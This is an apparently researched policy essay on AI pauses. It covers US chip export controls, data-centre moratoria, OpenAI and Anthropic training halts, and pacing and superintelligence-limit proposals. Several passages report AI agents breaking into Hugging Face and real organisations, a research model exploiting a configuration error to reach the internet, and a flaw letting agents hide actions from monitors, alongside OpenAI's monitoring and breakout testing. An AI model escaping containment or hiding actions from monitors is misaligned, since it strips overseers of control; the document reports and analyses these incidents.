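Renting out advanced American AI chips became a large business. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips fell in China, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of them. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in a data centre in a nearby country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American agency in charge of the controls had said that its rules did not cover providing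 computing power as a service.

Smuggling is harder to measure, because the people who know most about it have reason to keep quiet. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwells to China. If the study is right, Chinese developers got Blackwell computing power despite the controls, but the study doesn't show how. The patterns indicate only the type of chip, and a Blackwell rented in Malaysia should leave the same patterns as one smuggled into Shenzhen.

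On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review calculates that this limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are, and a data centre's refusal to tell them counts as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, and that a data centre must get permission before it starts serving Chinese companies at a later date.

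By a rough calculation, a data centre just below the limit could perform as many operations in three months at full capacity as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, although a real training run would be less efficient and probably take more than twice as long. A Chinese company could also rent from several data centres that don't share work. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so some of the work could move there, where American officials could monitor it more easily.

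### Chips that China turned away

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip from its Hopper generation. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials feared the export ban was speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips, and hoped that limited sales would slow them. The conditions that followed in January included independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

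China was less eager to buy Nvidia's H200 chips than Washington had expected. By May, the US had allowed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden weaknesses.

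Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Their combined computing power is nearly 800 times what the new American rule lets a foreign data centre offer Chinese companies without a licence. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these products to China, without explaining why.

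| Source of computing power for Chinese developers | Rules in late November 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| H20 and H200 chips | The US licenses sales to vetted buyers; Beijing restricts H200 imports | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell and Rubin chips | The US forbids sales to China | Some Chinese models show signs of training on Blackwells |
| American chips rented abroad | The US requires a licence above a limit of about 758 H100s | The rule is too new to judge |
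| Chinese chips | The US restricts the foreign factories that could make them | Chinese suppliers dominate the home market |

The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would have nearly all the rest. This doesn't prove that the controls gave China a chip industry, though it is often taken as proof, because market share doesn't show how many chips anyone made. The Chinese share can rise without any increase in Chinese production, either because American chips disappear from the market or because Beijing presses companies to buy Chinese.

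### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Researchers who studied the Italian ban could use France as a comparison. The effect of the American chip controls is harder to evaluate because no country comparable to China kept its access to the chips, and nearly all the measurements of China's lag date from after the controls began. The lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, but without the controls it might have been two months, or still seven.

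Some critics think the controls backfired. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution article, which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers had to learn to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek's efficient models are the usual example. But DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia chips, so they show what a developer can do with slightly worse American hardware rather than with none. Engineers with plenty of chips also have reason to save computing power, since they can use what they save to train a larger model. And because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies can use them on far more chips.

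The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence of the controls' effect. They rented enough chips abroad to change the world's chip trade, and they spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on older-generation Nvidia products despite their government's disapproval. Companies don't usually do that if domestic chips are just as good. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting the rule withdrawn, but his remark is consistent with Chinese companies' purchases. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody has managed to measure by how much.

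Slowing China also doesn't necessarily delay superintelligence. American companies are ahead, and the controls don't limit how many chips they can buy. If chip factories can sell everything they make, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another customer, quite possibly an American developer. The January rule encouraged this by forbidding exports that would reduce the production capacity available to American buyers. The controls may therefore have lengthened the American lead without delaying superintelligence, and they could even have hastened it. A longer lead does give the leader more time to pause, if it wants to.

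### Rivalry and supply chains

The controls have also given China reasons to retaliate. After the November rule, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China supplies rare earths, gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need. It had suspended a ban on exporting the last three to the United States, but only until the end of November. A dispute over AI chips could therefore disrupt industries unrelated to AI.

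So far, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI. In September, while most of the restrictions were in force, they agreed to start a dialogue on its risks. In its account of the November summit, held days after the new rule, China promised more cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that Chinese leaders had become more comfortable with the controls because they were more confident in their own chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested the United States might sell China Blackwells in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

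Chinese confidence may make talks easier, but it would make a later pause harder to enforce. Carlsmith's hope of slowing many developers at once depends on a handful of companies controlling the supply of advanced chips, and Plan A depends on knowing where new chips go. Each Chinese factory that no longer needs foreign suppliers weakens those companies' control and makes new chips harder to track. Officials who want to keep the option of a joint pause should count this as a drawback of the controls, even if the controls achieve their military purpose.

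### Limits on data centres

Local restrictions on data centres have different motives. Residents usually object to higher electricity bills, water use, and noise. In August 2025 a developer withdrew its plan for a data centre near the wells that supply St. Charles, Missouri, and the city council then banned new ones for a year. A year later Texas, one of the largest markets for data centres, paused grid approvals for them.

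During a pause on approvals, owners of data centres that already have a connection can still use them to train a frontier model, if necessary by moving less urgent work elsewhere. A company that can't get a new connection can build in another state or generate its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so it is too early to tell from the computing power in use whether the Texas pause stopped projects or moved them.

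Singapore, which is short of land and electricity, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting applications again in 2022, with stricter efficiency standards. In the meantime, many developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has more space and cheaper power. Chinese companies later rented American chips in Malaysia, among other places, so Singapore's pause helped create the capacity that weakened US export controls.

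Even a moratorium that stops projects may delay AI only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that local bans block a fifth of the computing power that developers would otherwise have, and that they replace half of it elsewhere. Total computing power then falls by a tenth. If the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research slows by about 5 per cent, and work that would have taken 18 months takes 19.

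### What moves and what stays

Restricted work moves elsewhere fastest when it needs only an internet connection. Some Italians were looking for another way to reach ChatGPT on the first working day after the ban. Data centres took a few years to appear in countries near China and Singapore because they needed land, power and money. Chip making has been even slower to move, and four years after the first US export controls, Chinese companies were still buying American chips that were two generations old.

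*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing one it has already trained. Once the weights are public, no government can recall the copies, so a restriction on training has to take effect before the run is finished.

Restricted work tends to move to places where the rule doesn't apply and most of what the work needs already exists. These can be places with functioning governments and ordinary data-centre companies, such as Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese customers believed for several years that they were obeying the law. The November rule is meant to address this by applying to the customer instead of the chip. It covers Chinese-owned companies wherever they rent computing power, except in the United States.

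A global pause on training could use the same approach and apply to companies wherever they operate. Companies would then have fewer places to move to than under any restriction tried so far, though existing evidence can't show how many would try to move. In every case here, people who moved could continue the same work, often legally, and were trying to keep up with others who had never stopped. If everyone stopped together, the pressure to keep up would be weaker. But a developer that evaded the pause would gain more than an Italian programmer did by reconnecting to ChatGPT, because it would have no competitors at the frontier.

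## Pauses by AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough for them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that when careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful company sets the pace for the field.

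The pause by a frontrunner that Bostrom describes also depends on a lead, and American companies are usually only a few months apart. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is hostile to Anthropic, calls the company's later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". Yet by late October Anthropic had decided to delay training its next model without any rival agreeing to join in. Anthropic could still pause after dropping its old promise, but it was now free to choose when a pause should begin and end.

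### The record from July to November

The table lists the main halts in training. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

| Company and dates | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length and condition for resuming | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
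| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning on its newest models | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic paused some riskier training |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | External hacking evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training |
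| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests using its strongest models | 11 days, until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research runs and product releases | At least six weeks, until Anthropic is satisfied with security and alignment | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

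OpenAI had already made a smaller pause in July, when it suspended access to a model trained to work on its own for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company did this because the model failed during internal use in ways that the usual tests had not caught.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the August halt and notes that the largest planned runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI later said that the biggest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI published its own account of the September halt, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, so this account came out three weeks after the restart.

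Companies also held back finished models. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The closest Google came was restricting early access to Gemini 4 Argon, a much weaker measure than stopping a training run.

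Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model but does little to slow the developer. Staff can still use the model, including to build the next one. If the danger is that AI research advances faster than people can control it, a company that holds back releases but keeps training leaves most of that danger in place.

### How much of the work stopped

OpenAI's September halt went furthest because it covered internal use as well as training. Researchers at the leading companies now rely on their own newest models. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Switching off such a model slows research even if no training run is due. But the halt lasted 11 days, which is short compared with even the smallest lead between American companies.

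Anthropic's delay is longer but covers only pretraining, which by SemiAnalysis's projection now takes a small share of the company's computing power. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research runs have continued during the delay and will make up for some of it, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The delay matters more than pretraining's small share suggests, because every later stage of training starts from a pretrained model. Still, the small share means Anthropic has plenty of other uses for its chips while it waits, such as training its existing models further.

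A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that such a public claim would be dangerous to fake, since an employee would probably expose it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how much its decision delayed training. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The best independent evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did move a date. But large engineering projects often run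 late, and the prospectus can't show when training would have begun without the decision.

The delay won't be detectable in test scores either, even if a company lost every day it says it lost. At the usual rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, the most careful outside measurement, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 points and 11 days to 0.4, both well within the margin of error.

### Whether rivals followed

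In early September, before the incident that led to the wider halt, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) adds in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. OpenAI paused alone on 20 September, and on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

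Google did not pause either. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

These releases are weak evidence about how rivals respond to a pause. A model released during a pause has usually finished most of its training before the pause began, and Neon came out 12 days before Amodei announced the delay. It would be more useful to know whether Google moved its next training run earlier or later after hearing about OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, but Google has not said. The releases do show that Google saw no reason to hold back a model it considered the best in the world at an important task.

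The two companies that stopped may have lost roughly the same amount of time by accident. One of the LessWrong commenters suggests that OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by about as long as Anthropic now planned to pause. OpenAI's two halts add up to 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic, although OpenAI's largest run was idle for longer than two weeks. If the commenter is right, Anthropic could pause without falling further behind OpenAI, or without losing much of its lead if it had one. That is encouraging about what two companies might do together, but the similar delays came about through a string of security failures.

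OpenAI did copy one of Anthropic's measures, but that measure does not directly slow either company. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. These evaluators could check whether a pause is real. However, thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Carlsmith expected international inspectors to face the same difficulty, and it has arisen even between American companies and evaluators they chose themselves.

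### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI used its August halt to build a monitoring system, which it now requires whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. The system looks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work.

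The September escape came 23 days after the largest run restarted. A research model found a configuration error and used it to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, so the monitoring may have helped, but the August work had not made the training environment secure.

During its 11-day halt in September, OpenAI cut its research environments off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the faults before it resumed, so it has good reason to consider the halt useful. But *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told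 the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, UA.News reports. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It is hard to judge the value of those fixes without knowing how serious the problems were. The staff transfers may matter more than the delay itself, because those engineers can keep doing safety work after January.

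Much of this work makes it harder for an AI to escape or for a thief to break in. It doesn't show that the models have stopped trying to escape. Better containment lowers the chance of catastrophe only as long as it holds against a more capable system. Protecting the weights also helps preserve the lead that a later pause would use up.

Six weeks would still be a small part of the ideal delay. In Bostrom's 20 per cent example, a six-week pause would add about 4 years to expected life, a twelfth of what a perfectly timed pause would add. This assumes that the pause delays the launch of superintelligence by the full six weeks, which is unlikely when other companies are still training models.

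### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that its September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to inference, the work of running a trained model. A permanent addition of that size could easily cost more than a two-week halt.

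A company that halts training can offset part of the loss by using the freed chips to serve customers. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, so chips from the halted work could have brought in revenue. Whether OpenAI used them this way is not public.

Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the longest hold, which kept Mythos back from February to June, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue.

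Six weeks is about 1.4 months, or between a third and two-thirds of a lead of two to four months, so Amodei is right to call the delay substantial for a company in this race. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day he announced it, 11 days after they began trading. An index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the effect of his essay on the price is unclear. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month. The rise suggests that they did not think another two weeks would do the company much harm.

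### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei argued for slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research. He thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Bostrom makes the same argument for pausing late, but Amodei believes the useful period has already begun, before AGI. Anthropic's delay provides between a seventeenth and a ninth of the time Amodei wants.

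Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. In its full form, no human takes part. He thinks today's models can't do that but models in the near future might. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer and to let a government agency extend it. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

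The comparison is apt, though the effect depends on how much better each new model is. While a company waits, its researchers still have the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days loses only

w · (1 − 1/s)

days of progress at the new speed. The table, which is not Amodei's, shows the loss for each model.

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
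|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

As it should, the wait hardly delays a company whose models improve gradually, but it delays one whose models improve explosively by nearly the full waiting period. It also limits how many times a year a model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 such generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

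Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he can hardly find words for how inadequate the 14 days are. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and he now thinks 85 would have been fairer. As an optimistic case, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, while the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months, in the lower half of the range that Amodei says would help. The criticism therefore applies much more to what Anthropic has done than to what it wants the law to require.

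Both versions leave room for evasion. Somebody must decide which models advance the frontier, and a company could release several small improvements instead of a large one. The safety exemption is also hard to enforce because the same research often improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a better method of checking a model's work makes the model safer and can also provide the rewards for training a stronger one. For now, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research.

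*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: the wait, risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and direct limits on the pace of the frontier. UA.News explains that a law could limit the pace by capping the computing power used to improve models, or by forbidding companies to train or deploy models above a given level of capability without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the limit on capability. It should stay effective longer than a cap on computing power, which weakens as algorithms improve, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure capability to enforce it.

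In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, objects that no domestic speed limit will be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the race with China allowed.

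Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The danger from authoritarian states would largely disappear if China verifiably stopped as well. So thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he wouldn't. If Amodei wouldn't, he and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, and a trustworthy agreement with China would not make them agree.

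A LessWrong commenter offers a simpler defence of refusing to stop alone. Suppose that Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if they build superintelligence quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid, but every company can make it, since each is likely to think itself more careful than the rest. It is also not an argument against a shared speed limit, under which the company could stay in front and go more slowly.

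### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They propose that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue that people could lose control of even a system that perfectly shared human values if it were too far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

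They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right answer a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity scores and calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

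Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently. The differences can be large. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the second divides it into 30 per cent more pieces. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's will be 5.9. A common test text and unit would solve that problem. A more basic problem is that perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which accounts for most of the recent growth in training, can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI also proposes to use other evaluations, and it would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

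Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei does name a waiting period, and he wants an agency with the power to block releases. Altman calls his idea high-level and says the details will matter a lot. Until he provides them, a rival can endorse the proposal without changing its plans, much as AI experts could agree that companies should pause at "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities.

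OpenAI still has a good reason to want common rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company in that position can't tell whether pausing would reduce the danger or just leave a rival to create it.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

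Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that only companies with large legal teams can live with, so that the incumbents write the rules and then shut out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape its regulation to suit themselves. Critics can point to Amodei's September essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To a company trying to catch up, that sounds like a promise to preserve the current ranking.

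Amodei's reply to the charge of regulatory capture rests partly on the rules he asks for. He thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He would let states pass stricter laws than Congress, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they followed every federal rule. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. OpenAI says it wants a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner, but nothing in its proposal would create such an ecosystem. The economist Alex Tabarrok defends the companies by arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most voters distrust the industry.

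The charge that these proposals favor the leading AI companies fits some of them better than others. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would delay the leader while a company two generations behind could keep catching up. Audits and proofs of safety would be harder on small developers, because they cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one and are easiest to provide for companies that already have safety departments. Even so, anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit, and a start-up that builds products on other companies' models would seldom reach the thresholds for these requirements.

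Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. This objection would hold even if Anthropic's motives were pure. An agency able to extend a 90-day wait "significantly" could turn a slowdown into a ban, which is the ossification that Bostrom fears.

In October somebody leaked a draft of a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Semafor reported that one of the company's senior lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei writes in his November essay that they mostly should not. The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists end up supporting will be better evidence of what the company wants than either of his essays.

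## The political effects of calling for a pause

Campaigners were calling for a pause more than three years before any AI company tried one. Several of the harms on Bostrom's list could result from a campaign even if no pause follows, and by late 2026 there had been enough campaigns to check whether these harms had occurred.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree.

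There is no sign that any laboratory stopped because of the letter. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, whose largest version took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimates. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI may simply not have been ready.

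Governments did more, though none ordered a pause. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called for a summit and wrote that they shared the letter's core message, though they found parts of it alarmist. Few other official responses mentioned the letter. Britain promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models that month and hosted the Bletchley summit in November. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. These officials had also watched ChatGPT spread for months, so they might have acted without the letter.

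More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people with opposing politics, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. No government adopted the ban. Seven weeks after the statement, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration had wanted to curb those laws for months.

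The boldest proposal in the US Congress came in September 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes them as leading progressives. Their bill would pause the development of advanced AI, ban superintelligence and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

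| Call | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Pacing the Frontier letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; the signatories want the option to slow down | Not specified |
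| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | Once regulators have set safety requirements |
| The same bill | Superintelligence | Never |

Over three and a half years, the most ambitious demand grew from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds a human brain's abilities in most functions, or that could threaten humanity. This definition is much closer to what most researchers call AGI, so the ban would forbid the system that Bostrom wants developers to reach quickly and then hold back. Companies that broke the law could be split up, and their executives could go to prison for decades.

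Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for the bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Democrats are also divided. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

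### Lost credibility and ineffective rules

Bostrom's list includes both events that have happened and events that might happen. A harm counts as documented if it has occurred and evidence besides timing links it to calls for restraint. It counts as plausible if the mechanism makes sense but the evidence is partial, and as without evidence if nobody has shown a case of it.

The loss of credibility is plausible. Developers went well past GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and opponents noticed. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That August David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that the doomers had been wrong. But both men already favoured fast development. Showing that the 2023 letter lost goodwill would require finding people who took its warning seriously and later stopped listening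 because nothing had happened.

Amodei's change of position, however, shows that a person can reject an early call for a pause as premature and still support a later one. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, but by 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. Bostrom also worries about a pause that actually happens too early. The 2023 letter provides no evidence about this, because nobody paused.

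Another plausible outcome is rules that add paperwork without reducing risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require anyone to stop development. The law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. One failure doesn't make the law useless, and nobody has measured how developers would have behaved without it.

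Such rules could also become less effective over time. Nat Purser works for an institute that supports compulsory audits of frontier developers. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. An auditor who can't explain a model's behaviour may end up checking only whether the company has completed the required paperwork.

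### Backlash, party politics and violence

In August 2025, as part of the industry's counter-campaign, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

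That law requires safety plans and incident reports, not a pause, so the fund was reacting to regulation in general. With this much money at stake, the industry would probably have fought regulation even if nobody had proposed a pause. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports safety rules. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November proposal to limit superintelligence, so a company can fund the backlash and still ask for restraint later.

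Bostrom predicts that calls for a pause will make companies unite defensively and sideline safety researchers. The evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts this. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies, including chief scientists, signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, and Anthropic moved engineers into safety work.

The parties could split over a pause, but so far they are only partly divided on AI. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, though most Republicans say so too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Sanders–Casar bill may widen the division, since many Republicans will be reluctant to support a new federal department designed by two progressives.

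Violence has occurred, though it appears to be rare. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces a later attack to "doomer" ideas. AI safety groups condemned the attack, while some people outside the movement celebrated it.

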